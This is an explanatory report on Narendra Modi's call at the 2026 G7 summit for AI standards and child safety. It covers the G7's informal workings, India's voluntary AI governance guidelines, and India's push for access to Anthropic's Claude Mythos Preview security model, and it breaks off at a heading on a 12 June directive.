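# Narendra Modi's call for global AI standards and child safety at the 2026 G7 summit

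## The G7, its guest countries and the force of its statements

At the G7 summit in Évian-les-Bains, France, on 17 June 2026, the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, called for common standards for artificial intelligence (AI), protection for children who use it, access for democratic countries to the strongest models, and a share of the benefits for the Global South (the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific). India is not a member of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, and attended as a guest of the French president, Emmanuel Macron.

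The Embassy of India, Kathmandu's *English Translation of Prime Minister's statement during the G7 Summit* (2026) gives Modi's wording, which includes a few terms common in AI policy. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the models that qualify change as better ones appear. A standard is an agreed written specification of what a product or process must do, or of how to test it. Following one is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. A safe-by-design system is one whose makers treated safety as a requirement from the start, rather than adding it after release as what Modi called "an afterthought or an additional feature".

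### How the G7 works

The G7's members are Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union also takes part. Six of the seven first met in 1975 at Rambouillet in France, after the first oil crisis, to coordinate economic policy. Canada joined the next year. Russia belonged from 1998 until the others excluded it in 2014 for invading Crimea. According to the French Foreign Ministry's *France's action in the G7* (2025), the group has no legal existence and no permanent secretariat. One member holds the presidency for a year at a time. That country hosts the summit, organises the ministers' meetings, provides the resources for the work and decides which outside countries to invite. France held the presidency in 2026 and the United States takes it in 2027.

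The host has much control over what the summit discusses. In 2026 France ran seven ministerial tracks, including one on digital affairs, with almost 60 working groups. The leaders' political advisers, known as sherpas, prepare the final texts. On the summit's opening day, the French Foreign Ministry's *G7* (2026) listed the priorities for Évian as balanced growth, international partnerships, critical minerals, the protection of children online, drug trafficking, cancer and geopolitical crises. AI in general was not on the list, but the leaders discussed it with company executives at a working lunch on the last day, where Modi gave his speech.

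The host controls the agenda, but a text goes out in the leaders' name only if all of them accept it. John Kirton belongs to the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto, a network of scholars, students and professionals that tracks the summits. In *The G7 Evian Summit's Strong Performance* (2026), he argues that Macron designed the whole meeting so that US president Donald Trump would come, stay to the end and agree to everything. This meant leaving out subjects that Trump disliked, such as climate change. The leaders also adopted nothing general on AI, which Kirton attributes partly to the US government still working out its own position on common G7 rules.

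### India's place as a guest

India was one of five partner countries at Évian, along with Brazil, Egypt, Kenya and South Korea. Partner countries are non-members that the host invites to some of a summit's sessions, known as outreach sessions. At Évian these were on 16 and 17 June, according to an Indian foreign ministry official in News On AIR's *PM Modi to discuss issues of importance with world leaders* (2026).

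France brought the five partner countries into the preparatory discussions from the start of the year, so their role went beyond giving speeches. French diplomatic sources quoted in Open Magazine's *Why France Calls India a 'Top Priority' Ahead of the G7 Summit* (2026) said that India had "joined all the G7 tracks". *Évian 2026* (2026), published by the Policy Center for the New South, a Moroccan think tank, interprets the partners' inclusion as a deliberate move to turn occasional guests into "full-fledged stakeholders" in setting the agenda.

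The texts suggest that the partners had a more modest role. The one closest to Modi's speech is the G7 leaders' call on a safer digital space for minors. It lists the five partners as countries that "also support this call", and its last sentence attributes the content to "the discussion between G7 members", with the partners contributing "productive exchanges of views". So the members negotiated the text, and the partners commented on it and then endorsed it. *The G7 delivered, and displayed its limitations* (Kauffmann and Barchiche, 2026), an analysis from the French policy institute IDDRI, describes the partners as "invited but not necessarily co-authors", which seems about right. An Indian official may still have changed a line in a draft, but the published texts would not show it.

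A partner may also withhold its support, and India mostly did. According to Kirton's table, it backed three of the nine documents, those on cancer, Ebola and minors, while South Korea backed seven. This is a little surprising. When Macron invited Modi in February, their joint statement, which Northeast Herald's *G7 spotlight* (2026) quotes, called for India to help "mainly" with global economic imbalances and a new model of international partnerships. India backed neither of the summit's documents on those subjects.

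Nobody outside the group has a right to attend. South Africa, a regular guest in the past, did not come to Évian. Its government said the French embassy had blamed an American threat to boycott the summit, according to BizCommunity's *France Announces G7 Guest Nations With South Africa Absent Amid Geopolitical Sensitivities* (2026). France denied this and said it had chosen Kenya with a France-Africa summit in mind. South African President Cyril Ramaphosa then said no country had applied pressure. Global Summitry Project's *G7 France 2026, Évian-les-Bains Pre-Summit Discussion* (2026) presents both accounts and still describes some American influence as likely. Kauffmann and Barchiche treat the pressure as fact.

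India, by contrast, is close to being a permanent guest. Évian was its 13th G7 summit and Modi's seventh in a row, by the Indian foreign ministry's count. (In PMINDIA's *PM's departure statement ahead of his visit to France and Slovakia* (2026), Modi spoke of the eighth in a row, but he was counting invitations.) Rose (2026), in *G7 leaders' June summit to include India, South Korea, Brazil, Kenya*, reported that Paris wanted the partners there to widen support for its campaign on economic imbalances, much of which consisted of urging an absent China to raise domestic demand. India also chaired BRICS in 2026, the group of large emerging economies to which China and Russia belong, and the French Foreign Ministry's *Minister's meeting with Mr Subrahmanyam Jaishankar, India's external Affairs minister* (2026) mentions that role in stressing how closely France wished to involve India. The seven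 members' economic weight has shrunk, and Kauffmann and Barchiche think their influence now depends on building bridges to countries outside the group. India, in turn, gets a platform. In his departure statement, Modi promised to "give voice to the aspirations of the Global South", a role India claims for itself.

### What a leaders' statement can do

A statement by G7 leaders has no legal force. By contrast, a treaty binds the states that join it under international law, and a national law binds people and companies in one country, where courts enforce it. G7 statements also seldom have the precision of a technical standard, which may bind nobody but is exact enough for an engineer to check a product against it.

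Governments often prefer their agreements to be non-binding. In his *Second report on non-legally binding international agreements* for the UN's International Law Commission, Forteau (2025) notes that such agreements are growing in number and that several states want to protect their flexibility and informality. To tell a non-binding agreement from a treaty, he first looks for an express indication in the text. If there is none, he looks for other signs of what the parties meant.

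In the call on minors, the leaders "call on" companies, "support" approaches, "welcome" principles and "encourage" dialogue, and they qualify several passages with a reference to national circumstances and legal frameworks. Readers can easily mistake such language for a firmer commitment. No member promised to write or use a common standard for assessing AI models. *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) quotes from a sentence in which the leaders observe that scientific knowledge and evidence-based policymaking benefit from data sharing, impartial evaluations and common standards for assessing AI models, but it overstates that sentence by saying that the leaders unanimously agreed to these things.

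The force of G7 statements is political. The G7 Research Group calls the leaders' commitments "politically binding", meaning roughly that a leader who ignores one risks embarrassment rather than a lawsuit. Polly Botsford made the same point in the *Law Gazette* about the 2007 summit of the G8, as the group was called when Russia was a member. She thought the pressure behind its pledges could be stronger than law. That may be true of some pledges, but *Informally Governing International Development*, a 2024 study in *International Studies Quarterly*, starts from the premise that an informal body can affect policy only through the behaviour of others, such as member governments and formal international organisations.

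The members' ministers are the nearest such actors for the call on minors. The leaders asked them to meet regularly and to assess progress by the end of 2026. Such a deadline is unusual, since Kirton found a precise one in only eight of the 172 commitments made at Évian.

National law is a slower route that has worked before. The French Foreign Ministry credits the G7 with creating the Financial Action Task Force, whose recommendations against money laundering many countries have since written into law. Companies may also act before the law requires it. The call addresses "digital service providers" directly, and a firm that disregards it breaks no rule but gives governments an argument for making one. *Test for G7 leaders will be holding tech firms accountable*, from the children's rights group 5Rights Foundation, uses the call in this way to press for accountability.

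### The G7's record on AI before Évian

G7 leaders first included AI commitments in one of their texts in 2018. The group's main work on AI began in 2023, when members started the Hiroshima AI Process under Japan's presidency. The process produced guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI systems. In both, the G7 asks developers to look for risks before and after release, report publicly what their systems can and cannot do, and help develop international technical standards.

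In March 2024 the G7's digital ministers asked the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries with a permanent staff, to find ways of monitoring how organisations apply the voluntary code, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024). Companies have been able to fill in the resulting questionnaire since February 2025, and the OECD publishes their answers. The first round brought 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. In May 2026 the OECD launched a simpler version with separate questions for firms that build models, firms that build applications and firms that deploy them. More than 50 organisations pledged to use it, and the OECD's list (2026) includes OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral AI and the Indian company Infosys.

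This scheme does not certify companies, although the French Foreign Ministry describes it as a mechanism to certify those who successfully apply the code. According to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*, the OECD stresses that a place on its list is neither an endorsement nor a certification. Companies describe their own practices in prose. The OECD's first analysis of the answers, summarised in EACCNY's *OECD finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers*, found that many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks, but this finding rests on what the organisations chose to write.

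The emphasis had changed by the 2025 summit at Kananaskis, Canada, where the leaders issued a statement on "AI for Prosperity". *G7 France* (Goheen and van Nieuwstadt, 2026) reports that the priority was getting governments and businesses, especially small and medium-sized firms, to adopt AI. Digital subjects made up 47% of all commitments that year, by Bitter's count, and the share fell at Évian. The table lists the digital counts from *G7 performance on artificial intelligence, information technology and digitalisation* (Scott, 2026) beside Kirton's totals. The last row uses only Kirton's figures.

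| Summit | Commitments on AI and digital technology | All commitments | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 23 | 315 | 7% |
| 2023 | 37 | 698 | 5% |
| 2024 | 33 | 469 | 7% |
| 2025 (Kananaskis) | 70 | 150 | 47% |
| 2026 (Évian) | 10 | 172 | 6% |

By these figures, Kananaskis was the exception and Évian a return to the usual level. They do not support Bitter's account of Évian as a break in a share that had grown at every summit since 2009. All ten of the Évian commitments concern minors. Kirton's figure may be slightly low, since he files each document under one subject, and Bitter quotes a request elsewhere in the Évian texts for a G7 group of cyber experts to share information about frontier models. Bitter also thinks the substance made up for the numbers, mainly because the heads of the leading AI companies met G7 leaders for the first time. That meeting may prove important, but it is not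 itself a commitment.

The fullest evidence on whether members keep their promises is the *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026). The G7 Research Group picked 20 of the Kananaskis commitments and scored each member +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for failure or contrary action, then converted the averages to percentages. The overall score after a year was 80%, compared with 92% for the 2024 summit and 96% for 2023. A commitment to sustain investment in AI adoption by small firms scored 88%, with partial compliance by Japan and the United States and full compliance by the other members. Scott (2026), in *G7 France*, gives an average of 74% for digital commitments over the whole history of the summits, which is hard to reconcile with her yearly figures, the lowest of which is 72%.

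These percentages somewhat overstate the members' compliance. Partial compliance counts as 50%, so a government that only partly kept every promise would still score 50%. Some promises are easy to keep, and continuing to spend money on AI adoption is surely one. The method also does not show whether a government acted because of the G7 or would have done the same anyway.

The lowest score among the 20 commitments assessed was 31%, for a promise to draw up a roadmap for standards-based markets in critical minerals, with a set of minimum criteria. No member complied in full. This is a single case and concerns minerals rather than AI, but of the commitments the group assessed, it is the closest to Modi's request at Évian that governments agree on common requirements and write them down.

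## India's position on AI before the summit

Before Évian, Modi had made most of the same requests at meetings of the G20 (a group of the largest rich and emerging economies), at AI conferences and at a summit that India hosted in February 2026. His government had meanwhile decided that India itself did not need an AI law.

### Modi's calls for global rules, 2023 to 2025

In August 2023, while India held the G20 presidency, Modi called for ethical AI at the B20, the G20's business forum, and said he was worried about algorithmic bias. According to Digital Watch's *Indian PM Modi advocates global AI framework* (2023), his government was planning to regulate AI to protect "digital citizens", a departure from its earlier position.

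At the G20 leaders' summit in September, Modi proposed a framework for "Responsible Human-Centric AI governance", which he presented as a step beyond the 2019 AI principles. He said almost nothing about what the framework would require, according to the transcript, PMINDIA's *PM's Statement at G20 Summit Session 3*. He was more specific about cryptocurrencies in the same speech, calling for global standards and citing the Basel standards for banks as a model. On AI, the leaders recommitted to the 2019 principles and agreed to continue discussions, according to *The G20 Summit*, an analysis from the German Marshall Fund, a think tank.

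Modi made a much fuller proposal in December 2023, at the summit of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, an intergovernmental group that India was about to chair. He argued that countries had agreements and protocols for other international problems, and that they should complete a global framework for the ethical use of AI within a fixed time. It should include protocols for testing and deploying "high-risk or frontier AI tools". In PMINDIA's transcript, *PM’s address at the inauguration of GPAI Summit 2023* (2023), he also asks the experts in the room how much testing a tool should go through before release, whether a software watermark could show that AI had made something, and whether auditors could sort tools into red, yellow and green by their capabilities. Modi did not say who would write or enforce the framework, but he came closer to describing a system of tests than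 he did in New Delhi in 2026.

Modi repeated the call fourteen months later, in February 2025, when he and Macron co-chaired the AI Action Summit in Paris. He asked for "collective global efforts to establish governance and standards" (PMINDIA, 2025). He added that governance was also about promoting innovation, which KrASIA's *Modi calls for AI governance and standards at Paris AI summit* describes as an echo of the French and EU position. He also announced that India would host the next summit, according to the Embassy of India in Paris's *Prime Minister co-chairs AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025).

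By the G20 meeting in November 2025, the framework had become a proposal for an international compact. Sea and Job, a news site, lists the principles Modi wanted in it: human oversight, safety-by-design, transparency, and strict curbs on the use of AI for deepfakes, crime and terrorism. He also warned that technology was concentrating opportunities and resources in a few hands, according to AI Spectrum India's *PM Modi calls for global AI compact, human-centric tech at G20 Summit*.

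### A domestic approach without an AI law

A few weeks before that speech, India had decided how to govern AI at home. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), which is responsible for AI policy, set up a drafting committee in July 2025 and published the resulting *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) on 5 November. The committee generally favoured letting each sector's regulator, such as the central bank in finance, govern the uses of AI, and leaving the underlying technology unregulated. It concluded that India did not need a separate AI law "at this stage".

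Its main reason was that existing laws already covered many of the risks. Using a deepfake to impersonate somebody can violate the Information Technology Act and the criminal code, for example, and the data protection act governs the use of personal data to train a model without consent. The committee also wanted AI to drive growth and thought burdensome rules could hold back a young industry. And it thought India knew too little about the harm AI was doing there, so it proposed a national database of AI incidents, to which organisations could report without fear of penalties.

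The committee recommended voluntary measures, such as codes of practice, technical standards and self-certification, instead of new duties. Firms that adopted these measures might get public recognition or access to a regulatory sandbox, where they could try a product under a regulator's supervision for a limited time, with some rules adapted. The committee expected the measures to produce evidence for binding rules, and said regulators might later make some of the measures mandatory.

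The committee acknowledged gaps in existing law. The Information Technology Act is more than two decades old, and its definition of an "intermediary" covers cyber cafes, but it is unclear whether it covers systems that generate their own content. The act's immunity for platforms probably does not extend to many such systems. The committee also wanted a review of the law against prenatal sex selection, because people could misuse AI models that read radiology images to determine the sex of a foetus. One of the committee's main examples of adequate existing law was the data protection act, which Parliament had adopted in August 2023 but which was not yet in force when the committee wrote.

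The government did not rule out a law. The committee's action plan put amendments to existing laws in the medium term and new laws, in response to emerging risks, in the long term. Like the committee, officials said existing laws were sufficient for the time being, according to a November 2025 news report on Magzter. The government began to move towards a law in July 2026. The action plan also put common standards and pilot sandboxes in the medium term, so at Évian Modi was asking other countries to develop things that India had only recently included in its own plans.

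Critics objected mostly to the reliance on companies' goodwill. The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, made the most detailed case in The Wire's *Green Light for AI, Orange for Rights*. It argues that "innovation over restraint", one of the guidelines' seven principles, creates a presumption in favour of deployment whenever regulators are uncertain. The principle applies only "all other things being equal", but regulators facing a new technology are uncertain most of the time, so even a tie-breaker could settle many cases.

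The foundation's other main objection concerns the state's own use of AI. It had asked for binding duties on high-risk systems, especially in welfare and policing, where people cannot switch to another provider. It points out that biometric mismatches can already exclude people from food rations. The guidelines do not require a public register of the algorithms that agencies use, or give people a right to a human alternative for essential services. The new oversight bodies would be administratively tied to MeitY, with no statutory independence and no clear power to halt a harmful deployment.

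*What It Will Take for India's New AI Governance Guidelines to Work*, an article in Tech Policy Press, praises the guidelines' stated values but calls the whole approach a bet on self-regulation. Amber Sinha is harsher, writing in *India's New AI Governance Plan Is Much Ado About Nothing* that the guidelines let the government tick off the need for a framework before its February summit but otherwise achieved little.

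Internet Governance Project's *India’s Report on AI Governance Guidelines Development* (2025), which comments on the January 2025 draft, makes a serious opposing case. It calls AI a "mythical generality" and argues that governments mostly need to work out how existing principles apply. Gender discrimination, for example, is already illegal in India, so anyone who can prove that an AI application discriminates can challenge it.

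This seems right about the law, but it relies heavily on proof. A rejected job applicant seldom has access to the system that rejected her, and the committee wrote that regulators did not fully understand the relationships between the firms that build and deploy AI. It proposed more transparency, mostly through reports that companies would publish voluntarily. So the disagreement is mainly about whether anyone could enforce the existing statutes without a new duty on companies and agencies to disclose what their systems do, and less about whether India needed a statute with "AI" in its title.

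### The MANAV vision

In his speech opening the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi on 19 February 2026, Modi set out five principles under the acronym MANAV, which is also the Hindi word for "human". He later told the leaders at Évian that the MANAV vision guides all of India's AI efforts, according to IANS's *PM Modi calls for human-centric AI and Global Cooperation at G7 Summit* (2026).

He spent about a sentence on each letter. The table gives his explanations from the English text, PMINDIA's *PM’s address at India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). The last column lists the existing Indian programmes that the government's press office, PIB, connects to each principle in *PM Narendra Modi’s Human-Centric AI Odyssey* (2026).

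| Letter | Principle | Modi's explanation | Examples from the press office |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | Moral and Ethical Systems | AI should rest on ethical guidelines | AI teaching in schools; a public pledge campaign |
| A | Accountable Governance | Transparent rules and robust oversight | The IndiaAI Mission, a state investment programme; the 2025 guidelines |
| N | National Sovereignty | Data belongs to those who generate it | Indian chips, computing power and models |
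| A | Accessible and Inclusive | AI should be a multiplier, not a monopoly | Shared computing power and datasets |
| V | Valid and Legitimate | AI should be lawful and verifiable | New rules on AI-made content; work on auditing tools |

"Lawful" is the easiest of these to test, since a court can decide whether the use of a system breaks a particular law. How strict the test is depends on which laws exist. "Verifiable" is harder to test because Modi did not say what people should be able to verify. Later in the speech, he asked for authenticity labels on digital content, which he compared to nutrition labels on food. A regulator can check whether an image carries such a label.

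Accountable governance is partly testable. Anyone can check whether the rules are public and whether an oversight body has the power to stop something, though people will disagree about what counts as "robust". The press office's evidence is weak because the guidelines it cites are voluntary. Policing at the summit is a less flattering example. Global Voices' *India’s race to adopt AI sparks a deeper question* (2026) reports that police in and around the venue used facial recognition on live video to match faces against databases of suspects and repeat protesters. The police had 32 control rooms, and more than 20,000 personnel relied on the system.

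The test for national sovereignty depends on the translation. Modi's original Hindi phrase, reproduced in narendramodi.in's *PM Modi outlines the M.A.N.A.V. vision* (2026), is roughly "whose data, his right". In the English text, data belongs to those who generate it, while in another official summary, narendramodi.in's *PM Modi inaugurates India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), it belongs to its rightful owner, who may be someone else. For example, a hospital and its patient might both claim an image of the patient generated by the hospital's scanner. The press office writes mainly about the country's control over its data, chips and models, which would not necessarily give the patient any rights.

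Modi set no threshold for access or inclusion, though economists could measure both, for instance through market shares or the price of computing time. According to PMINDIA's *PM’s remarks in Leaders’ Plenary Session during the India AI Impact Summit*, he told leaders that India had 38,000 of the chips on which AI models run and would add 24,000 within six months. Others can check these figures, but they measure the supply of chips and don't show who benefits.

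The first letter stands only for an aim. Modi did not name the ethical guidelines he had in mind, so almost any developer could claim to follow some. The press office cites a Guinness World Record of 250,946 pledges of responsible AI use in 24 hours, but this is evidence of little more than a successful campaign.

Modi's more concrete requests in New Delhi were not part of the acronym. In the plenary he asked AI platforms to take a "glass-box approach", with safety rules that outsiders can see and verify. He called global standards an urgent need, but his examples were watermarks and clear sources for AI-made content, which are much narrower than the testing protocols of 2023. He said briefly that the AI space should be "child-safe and family-guided", much as a school curates its syllabus, but did not say who should ensure this or for which ages.

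His tone had also become more optimistic. In 2023 he had warned that AI could play the greatest role in destroying the 21st century, but now he said that India saw "fortune" in AI, not fear. He still discussed risk, and in the plenary he retold the paperclip problem to argue that humans must set AI's direction. In this thought experiment, a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips uses up the world's resources.

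### What the New Delhi summit produced

The main text of the AI Impact Summit was a declaration. The copy published by the Embassy of India in Belgrade, *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), lists 87 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency, as supporters. The countries include China, Russia, every G7 member and the four other partner countries at Évian. Costa Rica and Guatemala joined soon afterwards, bringing the total to 91, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026).

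Many governments could agree to the declaration partly because it requires little of them. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in about two pages. The endorsers mostly "take note of" or "recognize" other initiatives, such as a platform for sharing successful uses of AI and a playbook on training workers. The declaration does not mention children or common standards. The closest it comes to standards is the Trusted AI Commons, a collection of tools, benchmarks and best practices that each country can adapt as it likes.

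Both omissions are odd for a summit whose host called for child safety and global standards in his opening speech. The speech probably came too late to change the declaration. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a draft of 10 February that circulated among EU governments, is nearly identical to the final text. Neither version shows whether India had tried to include these subjects and failed, or had preferred a text that everyone could sign.

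The Indian government announced the voluntary New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which leading AI developers endorsed. The Indian participants included Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani.ai and Soket, according to IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South*. Under one commitment, companies will publish anonymised, aggregated data on how people use their systems, to help governments understand the effects on jobs, skills and productivity. Under the other, they will improve how they evaluate models in different languages and cultures.

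The first commitment is due by the next AI summit, and companies are to report progress through channels such as the G7's Hiroshima reporting framework, according to *The Big Picture*, a review by the consultancy The Asia Group. In *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026) call the language requirement clear but non-binding, and credit years of research and advocacy for it. Fortune's *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes both as safety commitments. This overstates their role in safety, since neither requires a company to test a model for danger before releasing it. Usage statistics are mainly an economic tool, though evaluation in more languages could well improve safety if it reveals safeguards that work in English but fail in Hindi.

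The declaration treats access as a matter of cost and infrastructure. Its endorsers want AI resources to be more affordable, and they take note of a non-binding Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI. The text does not address countries that can afford a frontier model but are refused one by its developer or the developer's government. The 2025 guidelines had listed geopolitical instability among the risks to AI supply, and Modi touched on the problem when he complained that some countries and companies treat AI as a "strategic asset" to develop in secret. In February, he proposed open code that everyone could share as the solution.

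## The dispute over access to the strongest AI models, April to June 2026

In February, Modi could still discuss access mainly as a matter of cost, chips and open code. By the time he reached Évian, the US government had ordered an American company to block all foreigners, including citizens of the closest US allies, from using its two best models.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

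On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software, and said it did not plan to release it to the public. Instead, under a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations to use in finding and repairing flaws in their own systems. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners besides the company itself, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and the bank JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software got access.

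Mythos is a general-purpose model, though news reports often describe it as a purpose-built security tool. Anthropic attributes the model's skill at security to its skill at programming and reasoning, so other companies could expect to reach the same ability just by making their models better at programming. Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it thought many of them would do so within six to twelve months.

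By April the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times. These examples come from the company, but the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, also found a large advance. According to ThePrint's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos* (2026), the model succeeded 73% of the time in expert-level hacking exercises that no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first to finish the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, which would take human professionals about 20 hours.

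Such a model helps both defenders and attackers because both start by finding a mistake in the code and working out what an outsider could do with it. Speed probably helps the attacker more, at least at first. An attacker needs only one flaw that works, while a defender has to confirm each flaw, write a repair, distribute it and wait for users to install it. Anthropic said in June that these later steps had become the bottleneck. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models* (2026) warned that frontier models could reportedly cut the time needed to find a flaw and build an attack on it from months to hours.

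Project Glasswing was meant to give defenders a head start, and organisations outside it got some of the benefit. Once Linux's maintainers fix a flaw, for example, a bank in Mumbai can install the fix. But the partners had little reason to look for flaws in the large amount of software that only India uses. Hundreds of millions of people there depend on connected public systems such as Aadhaar, the national digital identity, and the Unified Payments Interface, which handles over 18 billion transactions a month. Kazim Rizvi, who founded the Indian think tank The Dialogue, told ThePrint that a model like Mythos could combine mediocre flaws in several of these systems within hours, so it would not need to find one catastrophic flaw in Aadhaar.

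Rizvi called the exclusion of Indian industry "a security and sovereignty concern". An unnamed industry expert in the same article argued that the remedy was for vendors to attack their own products continuously and repair them faster, since the targets were ordinary banking software and operating systems. The expert considered an Indian-built model irrelevant. The advice is sensible, but how well vendors can attack their own products depends on their tools, so it also supports getting access to Mythos.

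### India's requests in April and May

Indian payment companies were among the first to ask Anthropic for access to Mythos. By 17 April, Razorpay, Pine Labs and One97 Communications, which runs the payment app Paytm, had pressed Anthropic to let them test their own systems with the model, according to Bloomberg's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026).

The government's first visible step came on 23 April, when Finance Minister Nirmala Sitharaman and IT Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw met the heads of the banks. Sitharaman called the threat unprecedented, though she admitted that "not much is known" about Mythos. She asked the Indian Banks' Association to set up a joint mechanism for responding to attacks, and told banks to hire the best security specialists and report any suspicious activity immediately. She also wanted banks and agencies to share information about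 threats in real time, according to News On AIR's *Finance Minister Nirmala Sitharaman, IT Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw chair meeting* (2026). Banks could do all of this without access to Mythos, and most of it would have been good advice a year earlier.

Three days later CERT-In, the government agency that responds to cybersecurity incidents, issued a high-severity advisory. It warned that frontier models could find flaws, write code to exploit them and run multi-stage attacks with very little human help, according to Zee Business' *CERT-In flags ‘high-severity’ AI cyber risks amid Claude Mythos concerns* (2026). The agency asked organisations to assume that attackers could exploit any newly disclosed flaw within hours, and to install critical patches within 24 hours of release.

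The advisory lacks the statutory force of the directions that CERT-In issued in April 2022. But Indian regulators increasingly treat such advisories as a benchmark for compliance, according to the law firm Khaitan & Co (2026), and CERT-In has previously asked organisations to show that they followed the relevant ones. It is unclear whether the organisations could meet a 24-hour limit. ThePrint writes that India's public sector banks and government departments do not work on such timelines.

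Kumar (2026), in *India In Talks With US, Anthropic To Get Mythos' Early Access*, reported that by the end of April the Indian government was negotiating with both Anthropic and the US government. No US rule then required Anthropic to ask permission before giving a foreign organisation access, but in practice the company was consulting the US government. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reported that officials had objected to a plan to add about 70 companies, citing security and a shortage of computing power. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint" and that it was discussing additional participants with the government, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

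Accounts differ on what India wanted. Kumar describes India as looking for ways to give Indian companies access. According to MyInd's *India secures early access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI for critical sectors* (2026), which relays reporting by the *Economic Times*, officials said the government was concerned with critical infrastructure and would not represent private companies. Nasscom, the software industry's association, made the case for the companies in its own talks with Anthropic.

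In May the Indian government also asked Anthropic to host its Claude models on servers in India. Officials argued that banks, telecom networks and critical infrastructure could not rely on AI systems running under a foreign jurisdiction, according to Outlook Business' *India Wants Anthropic's AI Models To Be Hosted Locally Amid Cybersecurity Fears* (2026). For Mythos, this was probably harder to grant than access alone, because the US government was worried about who could use the model and was unlikely to welcome copies of it in data centres abroad.

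The best account of India's difficulty is *Securing Access to Frontier AI* (Chaudhuri, 2026), by Rudra Chaudhuri of the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank. Chaudhuri expected countries such as Japan, South Korea, Britain, France and Germany to be among the first to get access, because many of them already had agreed procedures with Washington for handling controlled technology. India is not a treaty ally of the United States. Export waivers for jet engines and drones had required enormous effort, and a push from the White House finally secured them. Chaudhuri proposed a "Trusted AI Corridor", in which the two governments would agree in advance on the assurances Indian users must give.

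Chaudhuri also thought India had some leverage. American companies were investing heavily there, including over $30 billion from Microsoft and Google in eight months, and a government shut out of their best models could make it harder for them to do business. This argument seems more likely to persuade the companies than American security officials, who do not lose revenue if a model is withheld from India. Chaudhuri acknowledged that India's alternatives were weak, and considered it close to reckless for a country with a contested, militarised border with China to run proprietary Chinese models on sensitive systems.

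### What India received in June

On 2 June Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, twice as many as the White House had reportedly objected to in April. It said it had worked with the US government on the expansion. The additions included providers of power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic estimated that for most of them, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people.

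India was on the list the *Financial Times* obtained, along with Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and eight European countries. Outlook Business' *What is Anthropic's Mythos AI and What Does India's Access Mean?* (2026), which relays the list, calls India's inclusion notable because India belongs neither to NATO nor to the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries. Of the others, only neutral Switzerland had no comparable security tie to the United States. At least on paper, India had moved up the queue faster than Chaudhuri expected.

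It is less clear who in India got access. Officials told the *Economic Times* on 3 June that fewer than ten organisations had received it, that they worked in cybersecurity, telecoms, banking and finance, and that the large IT services companies were not among them. A week earlier, officials had told Bloomberg that Infosys and Tata Consultancy Services were testing their software for vulnerability to Mythos. If both accounts are right, those companies were working through some other arrangement. By 6 June, sources were saying that the organisations with access included government agencies as well as private firms, according to Rediff's *Indian Firms Gain Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI For Cybersecurity* (2026). Nobody named the organisations. One official said Anthropic had asked participants to keep quiet for a couple of days and would announce the names itself, but Free Press Journal's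 *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026) still named none on 8 June.

The reports are vaguest about the state's own agencies. The officials who confirmed that the companies had received access said that the government "will receive" a preview of the model through selected public bodies, which "could" include CERT-In. Vajiram & Ravi, a company that coaches civil service candidates, summarized an *Indian Express* report in *Project Glasswing*. The summary says that CERT-In and three other agencies had received access or were in line for it, which does not establish whether any of them already had it.

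Anthropic's announcement partly explains the confusion. Each new organisation had to meet the company's security requirements "before they gain access", so it could be on the list for some time without being able to use the model. Later evidence suggests that CERT-In was in this position or had not yet been admitted. On 3 July S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at MeitY, said that India was still talking with the Americans "to get access for Project Glasswing", according to Prokerala's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026). Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos* (2026) reports that in November CERT-In was only about to start using Mythos.

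It seems most likely that Anthropic selected a handful of Indian organisations in early June, that some of the private ones may have begun using the model, and that the government's main cybersecurity agency had not. The headlines about India gaining access would then be accurate, and the government would still have had reason to keep requesting it. India would also have gone to Évian with little working access to lose, but with promised access that Washington could interrupt.

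### The directive of 12 June

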